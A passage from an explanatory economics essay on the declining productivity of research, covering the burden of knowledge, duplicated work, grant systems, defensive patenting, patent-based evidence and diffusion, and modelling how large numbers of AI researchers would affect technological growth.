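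A new researcher can respond by studying longer, which leaves less time for discoveries, or by learning a narrower field, which requires working with others. For example, Ted Hoff had the original idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who did.

Benjamin Jones tested this with 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology fields he studied. He also found the ages of about 56,000 inventors through a public website of birthdays. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he counted how often solo inventors switched fields from one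 patent to the next. This rate fell by about 6 percent per decade.

Benjamin Jones then compared fields, measuring how much there was to know by the number of earlier patents behind an invention. Inventors in fields with more to know worked in larger teams and specialised more. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for patents on amusement devices. But inventors in almost every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones's explanation is that people avoid fields that require more training unless the rewards are better. In his account, fewer people enter those fields, so each entrant faces less competition, and entrants specialise more instead of studying for longer.

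His model also shows what this does to growth. In the notation of the idea production function, it makes

β = f + b × n

where f is how fast ideas themselves get harder to find, n is the percentage by which each researcher's expertise narrows when technology advances by 1 percent, and b is the percentage of output a researcher loses when that expertise narrows by 1 percent. The burden of knowledge is therefore one of the reasons β is above zero, and data on growth and researcher numbers can't separate it from a shortage of ideas.

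The measured trends are too small to explain most of the decline in research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues estimate at about 5 percent a year for the American economy. Starting work 0.66 years later each decade shortens a 35-year research career by about 2 percent per decade. If expertise narrowed at the same rate as field-switching by inventors declined, and output fell in proportion, the burden of knowledge would add about 0.4 to β when technology grows 1.5 percent a year.

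Larger teams could explain more of the decline. If inventors took part in no more projects than before, the growth in team size would have cut patents per inventor by 1.2 percent a year, about a quarter of the decline. But this estimate ignores any improvement in the patents larger teams produce. People may also work together more because communication has become cheaper.

The age figures have other problems. Benjamin Jones found ages for only a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they weren't a random sample. He also left out people who started late, but Brandeis University's *The age of invention* reports that 22 percent of first-time inventors in a later study were over 50. Commenters on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* ask whether researchers are getting older just because the population is. This could explain some of the rise, because falling birth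 rates after 1960 made Americans aged 25 to 35 slightly older on average by 1999. Population aging less easily explains why fewer inventors switch fields.

The average age at which Nobel Prize winners did their winning work also rose, by 5.83 years over the twentieth century, according to History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers*.

Tabarrok's main objection is that new theories often replace old ones instead of adding to them. Astronomers no longer have to learn to predict the planets' positions with the sun going around the earth, and students who know algebra can skip many of the geometric methods of ancient Greece. *It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation*, a reply to Tabarrok, argues that science is "cumulative almost by definition", because it aims to collect good explanations. Better theories can reduce what people have to learn, but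 they didn't do so often enough to stop specialisation from rising in 34 of Benjamin Jones's 36 fields.

### How much work do researchers duplicate?

Duplicated work, which λ allows for, could matter more than ability or training, but economists know very little about it. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication when they estimate that American research productivity fell 41-fold. If λ were 0.2, the 23-fold rise in research effort would have had less effect than a doubling of effort without duplication, and productivity would have fallen only about threefold.

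In *Stepping on Toes in the Production of Knowledge* (2020), Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves combined the published estimates of λ and found an average of about 0.2. Many of those estimates compare research spending with patents. This may make λ look too low, because a patent on a major invention counts the same as one on a trivial improvement, and errors in measuring research hide some of its effect. The estimates may also combine the effects of duplication and lower ability, since an organisation that hires many researchers at once may have to settle for less able ones.

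Charles Jones and John Williams found in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000) that companies usually do less research than is good for society, because others benefit from their discoveries without paying for them. Companies did too much research only when duplication was severe and interest rates were also high. Duplication can therefore be common without making extra research a waste. Some duplication is also useful, as when two laboratories try different routes to the same vaccine and only one works.

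Researchers have reason to avoid duplicating each other's work. In Benjamin Jones's model, they earn less in a crowded field, so they spread out across fields and topics. How much they duplicate then depends partly on how many worthwhile topics there are, and λ may differ across fields and periods.

A low λ does not change predicted growth, because the long-run data determine only the ratio λ ÷ β. A λ of 0.2 would mean a β of about 0.7 and the same growth. Ekerdt and Wu explain that lower ability has a different effect, because average ability depends on the share of people who do research. If that share stays constant while the population grows, average ability stops falling. But duplication depends on the total number of researchers, so it keeps getting worse as long as that number rises.

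### Paperwork, grants and caution

Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and physicist Michael Nielsen brought these concerns to a wide audience in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018). They asked scientists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s above later ones. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated newer discoveries only slightly higher than older ones, although science had far more people and money by then. The survey can't show whether institutions are to blame or whether the biggest discoveries came first.

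Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen later called for a new field of "progress studies" to find out which institutions help people make discoveries. People in the field often complain that scientists spend too much time on administration. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American universities and government agencies, surveyed scientists with federal grants and found that they spent 42 percent of their research time on administrative work in 2005 and 44 percent in 2018.

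Paperwork is a serious waste of scientists' time, but it can't explain much of the long decline in their productivity. Even if they had done none in 1950, losing 44 percent of their time to it would have cut their productivity by a factor of 1.8, but the actual fall was 41-fold. The share of time lost to paperwork also hardly changed between 2005 and 2018.

Grant systems may do more harm by making scientists cautious. A panel that has to agree on a proposal may prefer a project that is sure to produce something, and scientists who need to renew a grant every few years have little reason to try anything that could fail. When Collison, Cowen and the biologist Patrick Hsu surveyed scientists funded by their Fast Grants programme, 78 percent said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding as they wished.

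Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso provide better evidence in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared ordinary grant holders with similar biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists long-term support and tolerates early failure. The institute's scientists published 39 percent more papers, and almost twice as many in the most-cited 1 percent. Some of the difference may arise because the institute gives more money and is good at picking promising people. But even if better grants doubled the output of every scientist in the country, that would offset only about 13 years of declining research productivity at the rate Bloom and colleagues found.

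Institutional explanations also don't easily account for how widespread the decline is. Chip makers and seed companies don't depend on federal grant panels, yet their research productivity fell too. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* argues that people misread the evidence when they conclude that our culture has become worse at finding ideas, because ideas naturally get harder to find in any culture. This is a good reason to doubt that institutions are the main cause, but they may still contribute, since large companies have their own bureaucracy and caution.

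### Research that protects market positions

Companies can also stop rivals from innovating. In *Rent Protection as a Barrier to Innovation and Growth* (2007), Elias Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos build a model in which established firms spend money on lawyers, lobbying and secrecy to make it harder for newcomers to replace their products. In a larger economy, each firm has more profits to defend, so it spends more defending them. Newcomers then need more research for each successful innovation, so a growing research force produces only constant growth. In this model, subsidising research can raise growth permanently.

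Plenty of evidence shows that firms behave this way. When Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed American manufacturers in 1994, about four in five gave blocking rivals as a reason for patenting new products. Drug companies also patent small changes to their medicines to keep cheaper copies off the market. But firms may patent an invention to block rivals even if they did the research for another reason, and nobody has a long-run estimate of how much research is defensive.

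If defensive work were the whole explanation, it would have to take up almost all of today's research. If no research was defensive in 1950 and non-defensive research is as productive as it was then, a fifteenfold rise in researchers with no rise in growth would mean that 14 out of every 15 researchers now do defensive work. The share can be smaller in the model because lawyers and lobbyists also make everyone else's research harder, but legal obstacles can't explain why it is hard to fit more transistors on a chip. Defensive work may be important in some industries, such as medicines, but it is unlikely to be the main reason growth stayed flat. Weaker competition between firms could also slow the spread of new ideas, but that is a separate problem from the productivity of research.

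### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Those who think science has become too cautious often cite *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published in *Nature* in 2023. Clancy explains the idea behind their measure in *Age and the Impact of Innovations*. If a discovery makes older work obsolete, later scientists will cite it without citing the papers it built on, but if it only adds to that work, they will cite both.

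The score runs from −1 for a paper that only builds on earlier work to 1 for one that completely replaces it. Park and colleagues calculated it for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, and the averages fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew so much.

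Much of the measured decline in disruptiveness may come from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible disruptiveness score, because no later paper can be counted as citing its sources. Such records are more common among older papers, often because the database missed their references. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that most of the decline disappears without these records. Park and colleagues replied that they still find a decline after excluding them.

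Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised another problem in 2024. Papers now have many more references, so a later paper that cites a discovery is more likely to cite at least one of the discovery's sources too. This lowers its disruptiveness score even if the discovery is just as original. It is therefore unclear how much disruptiveness has fallen, but the headline figures of 90 percent or more are probably far too high.

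Even a real decline could have several explanations. *Invention and the Life Course* (Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman, 2021) found that inventors' patents become less disruptive as they get older, so an ageing research workforce could lower the average even if grant systems stayed the same. A growing burden of knowledge or a shortage of big ideas could also lower it.

### Which causes would end, and which could people reverse?

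The average ability of researchers stops falling once the shares of people who go to college and into research level off. The earlier loss remains, though universities and companies could recover some of it by choosing and training researchers better. Removing the barriers that keep able women and poorer students out of research would also help.

The burden of knowledge will keep growing as long as knowledge does, unless simpler theories or better teaching reduce the time it takes to learn a field. The burden exists because people can learn only so fast, so it may not apply to AI systems in the same way. Duplication of research will persist as long as the number of researchers keeps growing, but scientists could reduce it by sharing their plans and failed results.

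Governments and companies could cut paperwork, fund research less cautiously and curb defensive patenting fairly quickly. But in the semi-endogenous model, these reforms would raise the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. If everyone in research lost 44 percent of their time to administration and a reform gave all of it back, research effort would rise to 1.8 times its previous level. With β at 3.1 and no duplication, technology would eventually be about 21 percent more advanced than without the reform.

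## Do new ideas add less to growth than they used to?

Research could be producing as many good ideas as ever while the economy gets worse at using them. If plant breeders kept improving corn but farmers became slower to buy the new seed, yields would grow more slowly. Bloom and colleagues would then record a fall in research productivity, because they infer the flow of ideas from growth. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that something like this has happened across the American economy, and that ideas "might just be harder to sell".

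To check this, economists need a count of ideas that doesn't depend on growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patents. It matches American patents to Census Bureau records of almost every private employer outside farming from 1977 to 2021. This lets it test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

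### Does research still produce patents?

Fort and colleagues found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half between the late 1970s and 2012–2016. Economists in the 1990s had reported a decline in patents per researcher, and patents per dollar did fall among publicly listed companies. But those companies' share of American patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, partly because patenting moved out of manufacturing. Manufacturers held over 70 percent of patents in the 1970s and 30 percent in the 2010s.

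Changes in survey coverage may account for some of the increase. The ratio includes only firms in the government's research surveys, which until 1992 covered only manufacturers known to do research. On the other hand, Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues divided it by graduates' pay, which usually rises faster. By Bloom and colleagues' method, patents per researcher would have risen by more than half.

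Individual firms also seem to get more patents from extra research than they used to. A firm that doubled its accumulated research spending typically got about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more in 2012–2016.

Fort and colleagues then tested whether firms in general were getting fewer patents than their research spending and past record would predict. They ran 18 versions of the test, using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear, steady decline in only two. But one of those two was the most direct comparison, between patents granted and research spending, and in it patents grew much more slowly than spending predicted. The evidence is therefore more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

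More patents per dollar would not contradict Jones's semi-endogenous model. Under Romer's equation, if the stock of ideas tripled, patents per researcher should also triple. If they rose by only 50%, β would be about 0.63. Each researcher would find more ideas than before, but it would still take more and more researchers to make the stock grow by the same percentage. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that an extra research dollar raises the growth rate of ideas.

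### Do patents measure ideas?

Firms can take out more patents without having more ideas. In 1982 Congress created a single court to hear patent appeals, which made patents easier to defend. In the 1990s the courts became more willing to allow patents on software and business methods. Many firms patent mainly to block rivals. Other firms keep their inventions secret, so patent counts can also understate the number of ideas.

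Patenting surged while productivity growth did not. *Beyond Patents*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that patents must therefore be a poor measure of innovation. But this assumes that more ideas would have produced more growth, which is the point in dispute. The article also cites Anne Marie Knott's finding that companies' revenue per dollar of research fell by 65 percent in 30 years, which could mean that the ideas got worse or that the market for them did.

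Fort and colleagues use two measures of patent quality to deal with this problem. One counts how often other firms' patents cite a patent in its first five years. The other identifies breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Per research dollar, both citations and breakthroughs were higher at the end of the period than at the start. Breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell steeply before starting to recover.

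Neither measure is fully convincing. Patent citations have become harder to interpret because a small number of patents now make most of them and cite less closely related patents than in the past. The other measure counts a patent as a breakthrough if it is in the top 5 percent for novelty after subtracting the average for its year, so the count would not change if all patents became less novel to the same degree.

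In an earlier version of the paper, published under the same title, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) estimated what each patent was worth to its owner from how far the company's share price moved when the patent was granted. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 21 percent more total patent value, but by 2012–2016 it was associated with no increase. The 2026 version leaves this result out of its main text.

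The 2025 version found that, after allowing for research spending, the value of firms' patents rose over time, but the link between doing more research and owning more valuable patents disappeared. Asterisk's description of the result as a fall in the value of the average patent is therefore not quite right.

Fort and colleagues suggest that new inventions may increasingly take sales from older ones, or that a few dominant technology companies may hold back output and buy up competitors. A simpler possibility is that large research spenders now file many extra patents of little value. Counting those patents would also make their research look more productive than it is. But market value is an imperfect guide to a patent's usefulness, because an owner can profit a lot from a patent that merely keeps a rival out and may earn very little from one that helps a whole industry.

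Patents therefore give fairly good evidence that invention hasn't collapsed, but they can't show whether the typical idea is as important as it was in 1977.

### Do patents still go with growth?

Firms with patents make up less than 1 percent of American firms but accounted for 28 to 72 percent of the country's sales growth, depending on the period. Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's patent stock over five years with the growth of its sales per worker. An extra 10 percentage points of patent growth went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker between 1977 and 1982, and 3.7 points more between 2012 and 2017. The 2025 version of their paper, which tested this link only for listed companies, had found that it stayed steady.

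They also estimated how much of the growth in patenting firms' total sales was associated with new patents, how much with hiring, and how much with neither. The table shows their estimates summed by decade, in percentage points. Some rows don't add up because of rounding.

| Period | Sales growth | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1987 | 7 | 5 | 10 | −7 |
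| 1987–1997 | 38 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| 1997–2007 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| 2007–2017 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Patents account for about 27 percent of growth over the four decades. The claim that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find is based on the last column. The figure in that column fell sharply after the 1990s, but it was no lower in 2007–2017 than in 1977–1987. The 1987–1997 figure is also high partly because the census began to cover finance, insurance and real estate in 1992. The figures show a boom that ended, with little sign of a decline over the whole period.

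Growth from patents didn't rise either. It was 5 points in the first decade and 4 in the last, while research spending nearly tripled, so growth from patents per research dollar fell to roughly a third of its former level. The original puzzle therefore remains. If other forces had only hidden the benefits of extra research, the contribution of patents should have risen while the last column fell. That contribution might look somewhat better if the table used sales per worker, where the link with patents grew stronger.

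Fort and colleagues offer several reasons why the contribution stayed flat. As a firm's stock of patents grows, each new patent adds a smaller percentage to it. Important inventions may also come in bursts. And many American companies now design products at home but make them abroad, so some of the sales that result from their research don't appear in the American data.

A firm's own growth is also an incomplete measure of the value of its ideas. Some of the gain may come at the expense of rivals, whose productivity tends to fall when a competitor gets valuable patents. Other firms may also learn from the invention, and those benefits would appear in the last column of the table. If firms now learn less from one another, each idea would help fewer firms, which could have slowed the growth that seems unrelated to patents.

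### Why might ideas spread more slowly?

A country's productivity depends on how productive each firm is and how workers are divided among firms. Suppose two firms employ equal numbers of people, and one produces $100 an hour per worker and the other $150. The average is $125. If workers move until the more productive firm employs 60 percent of them, the average rises to $130, a gain of 4 percent, although neither firm has improved. Growth slows if fewer workers move to more productive firms each year.

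Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share from more productive ones, according to Asterisk's account of their paper *Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown* (2017).

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates looked instead at how quickly weaker firms catch up with the leaders of their industry. They built a model of competition between leaders and laggards to compare possible causes of the decline in business dynamism, which includes a fall in the number of new firms and rising market concentration. The possible causes included taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm and the rate of catching up. Slower catching up explained almost all of the decline. It reduces growth directly, because fewer firms use the best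 methods, and it may also leave the leaders with less reason to improve.

Akcigit and Ates interpret the slower catch-up of lagging firms as a sign that knowledge is spreading more slowly. Asterisk points out that the model only captures how likely a laggard is to catch up, and laggards may fail to do so for other reasons. For example, leaders might be using patents to keep others out, or new technology might require data and software that small firms can't afford.

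Decker and colleagues found that the best firms were not growing enough, while Akcigit and Ates found that they were too far ahead of other firms. Helping leading firms expand could ease the first problem but worsen the second.

*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests further causes. Slower labour force growth has reduced the rate at which people start firms. Established companies may also use political connections to protect themselves, though Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone could not explain the decline in dynamism.

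Weaker competition and slower diffusion could plausibly explain part of the recent slowdown. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP growth in US private nonfarm businesses fell from 1.3 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 0.6 percent in 2007–2019, then recovered to 1.0 percent in 2019–2025. But these forces can't explain why growth has stayed flat since 1950. To cancel out a fifteenfold rise in researchers, they would have had to make the economy fifteen times worse at turning ideas into growth. The number of researchers also grew fastest before 1970, while most evidence of slower diffusion covers the years after 1980.

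### How much growth comes from formal research?

Bloom and colleagues divide all TFP growth by research effort, as if formal research produced all of it. Direct estimates of research's contribution are much smaller. TFP in private business outside farming grew by 0.9 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of that to research paid for by private firms.

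This estimate covers only spillovers, the benefits other firms get from the research. The agency counts the gains to the firm that paid for the research as a return on capital, which adds another 0.1 points to growth in output per hour. The agency estimates spillovers indirectly, by adding up past research spending, subtracting an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date, and applying an assumed rate of return. According to its *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, the resulting stock of private research grew 3.6-fold between 1987 and 2019. Yet the estimated contribution to TFP growth fell from 0.3 points a year in 1990–2007 to 0.2 in 2007–2019.

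Public research is harder to assess, because governments may spend more on it when the economy is already doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined the history of every major postwar change in research funding at five agencies: the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They looked for changes that the state of the economy had not caused and followed productivity for up to 15 years afterward.

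When Congress increased funding for civilian research enough to raise the stock of public research by 1 percent, TFP rose by about 0.2 percent, though the effect became clear only after eight years or more. Some of the effect came from roads, schools and other public works that state and local governments built at the same time. After removing this part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that an extra dollar of civilian research capital adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year. They found no clear effect of defence research, perhaps because much of it is secret or is meant to improve particular weapons.

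The December 2025 version of *The Returns to Government R&D* attributes about a fifth of postwar TFP growth in the business sector to public research, down from about a quarter in the first version. If the share has also been a fifth since 1987, public research added almost 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, about as much as spillovers from private research. Together they would account for about two fifths of TFP growth, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour.

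*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI, does a similar calculation with the older figures. It attributes half of TFP growth to R&D and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

These estimates probably understate the role of research. They leave out research done in other countries, such as Germany and Japan, whose ideas American firms use. Many of the other sources of growth also depend on research. For example, workers who assemble a new kind of aircraft get faster with practice, but the gains shrink unless somebody designs another one. Jones's figure of 1.29 points a year for 1950 to 1993 is much higher, but he chose it to make his growth accounts add up, so it is closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

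The shift from public to private funding may be one reason research now adds less to growth. American government research spending has fallen relative to GDP since the 1960s, and the government funds far more basic science than companies do. Arnaud Dyèvre, who studied how companies benefit from publicly funded inventions, estimates that the decline in public research explains about a third of the postwar slowdown in TFP growth. The total number of researchers can keep rising while the research that most helps other firms grows more slowly.

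A smaller role for formal research doesn't by itself explain why growth stayed flat. If research always produced two fifths of TFP growth, that part should still have risen with the number of researchers, and it didn't. But a smaller role reduces what more research could achieve. With β at 3.1 and no duplication, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 25 percent if research is responsible for all TFP growth. If research is responsible for only two fifths and the other sources of growth don't depend on it, the same doubling raises technology by about 9 percent.

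## What would millions of AI researchers do to growth under each explanation?

The world has roughly ten million human researchers, so a million AI systems, each as productive as the average human researcher, would raise research effort by only a tenth. With β at 3.1 and no duplication, they would eventually make technology about 3 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Raising research effort tenfold would take 90 million such systems, and raising it a thousandfold would take almost ten billion. A system that runs day and night at several times human speed counts as many researchers, because research effort is measured by the amount of work done.

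### A single jump in research effort

Suppose technology has been growing by 1 percent a year when all these systems start work on the same day. Suppose also that they can do every part of research but don't improve AI itself. With the same β and no duplication, the formula for a k-fold jump gives these results.

| Years after the jump | Tenfold: growth, % a year | Tenfold: technology relative to its old path | Thousandfold: growth, % a year | Thousandfold: technology relative to its old path |
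|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 1.08 | 32 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.48 | 3.7 | 6.07 |
| 25 | 1.7 | 1.77 | 1.9 | 7.61 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 1.3 | 8.60 |
| In the long run | 1.0 | 2.10 | 1.0 | 9.28 |

After a tenfold jump in research effort, half of the extra growth is gone in about three years. Technology still ends up 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been, a lead of 74 years at the old growth rate, so a level effect can be very large. After a thousandfold jump, half of the extra growth is gone within two weeks. That timing isn't realistic, because even a perfect design takes longer than that to build. The long-run figure depends less on the timing, and it shows how steeply returns diminish. The thousandfold jump uses a hundred times as much research effort as the tenfold jump, but technology ends up only 4.4 times as advanced as it does after the tenfold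 jump.

Duplicated work slows these gains. Past data determine only the ratio λ ÷ β, so if λ were one half, β would be 1.55. Ten years after the tenfold jump, technology would then be 19 percent ahead of its old path instead of 48 percent. Ten years after the thousandfold jump, it would be 3.0 times as advanced as on the old path instead of 6.1 times. The long-run gains would not change, because they depend on the same ratio. They shrink only if AI systems duplicate each other's work more than people have. If β is 3.1 and λ is one half for AI researchers alone, the tenfold jump eventually raises technology by 45 percent and the thousandfold jump triples it.

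### A research force that keeps growing

Companies can keep adding AI researchers as long as they can add computing power or make the software cheaper to run. In the semi-endogenous model, this continued growth matters more than the size of the first jump. If research effort doubled every year, a continuously compounded rate of 69 percent, technology growth would approach 69 ÷ 3.1, or about 22 percent a year.

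After ten years of doubling, research effort would also be about a thousand times its original level. Technology would be 3.1 times as advanced as on its old path. That is less than after a thousandfold jump on the first day, because most of the researchers would have arrived late. But technology would keep growing by 22 percent a year until the doubling stopped.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how fast such a research force could grow. They start from the point where AI systems together do as much research as people do, which they think is likely within two decades and possible much sooner. They then project growth from two trends as of early 2025. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), and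 less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, companies could run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. At that rate, 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would outnumber the world's human researchers in less than a year and a half.

This estimate assumes that total research rises in proportion to the number of copies, and the tenfold fall in cost is uncertain. One result that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite implies that halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so running costs would fall only about threefold a year and the number of AI researchers would grow about eightfold. MacAskill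 and Moorhouse's conservative scenario assumes that training runs can't get any larger and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, which lowers growth to fivefold a year. Even then, research effort would rise about ten-million-fold in a decade.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse then calculate that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. They define a century of progress as a hundred years of TFP growth at 1.25 percent a year, the rate in their model when the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. They set λ at three quarters to allow for duplication, and use a β of 2.4, which Bloom and colleagues estimated for that λ.

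The 600-fold figure is based on effort jumping about 21-fold at the start and then growing by 40 percent a year. If effort rises smoothly instead, their equation requires a roughly 2,700-fold increase. The difference hardly affects their conclusion, because effort increases several thousand-fold in the conservative scenario. They calculate that this scenario would produce more than 300 years of progress in ten years. With smooth growth, the equation gives about 280.

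Researchers also need laboratories, equipment and people to carry out experiments. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use American data showing that about 70 percent of research spending goes on labour. They assume AI can multiply only the labour, while everything else stays fixed. A century of progress in a decade then takes about ten times as much AI effort as it would without this adjustment, and they round the total to a 10,000-fold increase. The adjustment assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, though with diminishing returns. If some experiments can't be replaced or hurried, that progress could take much longer.

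In another, less favourable equation, credited to Trammell, growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 percent a year to only 19.6 percent, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, with β at 2.4, a steady ten-million-fold rise over the decade produces about 35 years of progress instead of 300.

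The logarithmic equation can't describe the past if taken literally, because it implies that a research force a quarter of today's size would make no progress. But returns could start to diminish in this way once research effort rises far above today's level. The data cover a roughly fifteenfold increase in researchers, and nobody has observed what happens after a ten-million-fold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, but concede that the case is no longer clear under this equation. The result depends more on how returns diminish at very high levels of effort than on whether AI research grows fivefold or 25-fold a year.

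### Which limits on human researchers would apply to AI?

When laboratories hire more people, the average ability of their researchers can fall, whereas copies of an AI system are all equally able. If lower ability explains part of the past fall in research productivity, past data understate how useful adding AI researchers would be. Correcting for ability with Ekerdt and Wu's method lowers β from about 2.1 to 1.3. A tenfold jump in the number of researchers would then eventually make technology 5.9 times as advanced as on its old path, instead of 3.0 times. The correction matters much less in the first ten years, when it raises the gain from 61 to 77 percent.

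Identical copies have a disadvantage too, because they may all try the same approach. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study that found that scientists who use AI publish more but concentrate on a smaller set of topics. The study shows a correlation among human scientists, so it is only weak evidence about AI researchers. But a company running millions of copies could assign each a different problem, which no government can do with the world's scientists. So λ might be higher or lower for AI than for people.

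Counting researchers also hides the difference between having more of them and having better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes most models of AI progress for measuring both in the same unit. It describes an alternative by Cunningham and Shetty in which research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. In that case, a thousand times as many AI researchers would soon pick everything within reach and then achieve little until somebody built a more capable system. A more capable AI researcher might also be worth more than any number of weaker ones, much as the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1999 beat a team of tens of thousands of players who voted on each move.

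The burden of knowledge should affect AI less than people. Each person needs years to learn a field, but a company can train an AI system once and copy it. On the rough estimate that the burden adds 0.4 to β, removing it would lower β from 3.1 to 2.7. A tenfold jump would then eventually make technology 2.3 times as advanced as on its old path, instead of 2.1 times.

Better access to knowledge could help more than this suggests. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Someone who knows 10 ideas can combine them in 1,024 ways, and someone who knows 20 can combine them in more than a million. Most combinations are worthless, so the hard part is finding the good ones. In the paper's model, a researcher can draw on A^φ of the A existing ideas. If φ is one half, a researcher can draw on 100 ideas when there are 10,000, but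 only 1,000 when there are a million, so the share each researcher can draw on shrinks as the number of ideas grows.

AI that searches the literature raises φ. In the simplest version of the model, β equals 1 − φ, so raising φ from one half to three quarters would halve β. Because φ lies between zero and one, β can't exceed one in this version, so the model can't explain a β of 3.1 for the whole economy. Something besides limited access to knowledge must be making ideas harder to find.

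Two other models suggest that AI could make research less productive. In Mi, Xie and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2026), AI condenses existing knowledge and people turn it into new ideas. This saves researchers from reading everything, but it can discard details that would later have proved useful. If researchers have a moderate amount of knowledge to work with, the loss can outweigh the gain, which Mi and colleagues call an "AI trap". Faster AI progress still raises long-run growth in their model. They assume that only people can have new ideas, so the trap is a risk with AI research assistants but is weak evidence about AI systems that do the whole job. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), automating more research tasks eventually slows the growth of knowledge, partly because stronger competition pushes firms back towards combining similar ideas.

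### What if the extra researchers spread out over more products?

In the product-variety model, the effect of AI researchers depends on how firms use them. If firms bring out ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and keeps improving at the old rate. With an elasticity of substitution of 4, the extra variety would make people about 2.2 times as rich, almost the same gain as in the semi-endogenous model with β at 3.1, though for a different reason.

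But AI researchers don't buy products, so if the number of products depends on the number of buyers, it will stay the same and ten times as much research will go into each product. In the simplest version of the model, growth would then be permanently ten times as fast, as in Romer's model. So the number of products might not keep up with AI researchers, even if it kept up with human researchers in the past.

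In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell considers what would happen if AI automated both research and production. He argues that the product-variety theory leaves two main possibilities, depending on what keeps it from implying that economies should have cut the number of products long ago.

One explanation is that extra research on any single product has severely diminishing returns, as in *Growth Without Scale Effects*. In the extreme case, a product can improve only at some maximum rate, however many AI researchers work on it. Economic growth would still speed up, because robots could build more robots and better technology would let them do so ever faster. If robots initially increased output by 5 percent a year and products could improve by at most 2 percent a year, growth would take 35 years to reach 10 percent and another 35 to reach 20 percent. The growth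 rate would eventually pass any limit, but people would have decades to notice it rising.

The other possibility is that economies have always wasted most of their research on trivial variety. AI researchers could then bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a small range of products. They would not need to build anything, copy themselves, or be smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell finds this possibility much less plausible.

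Trammell also points out that people who study the effects of advanced AI almost always forecast growth with the semi-endogenous model. He and Korinek used it to discuss automated research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it too. He worries that the field settled on it partly by chance. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

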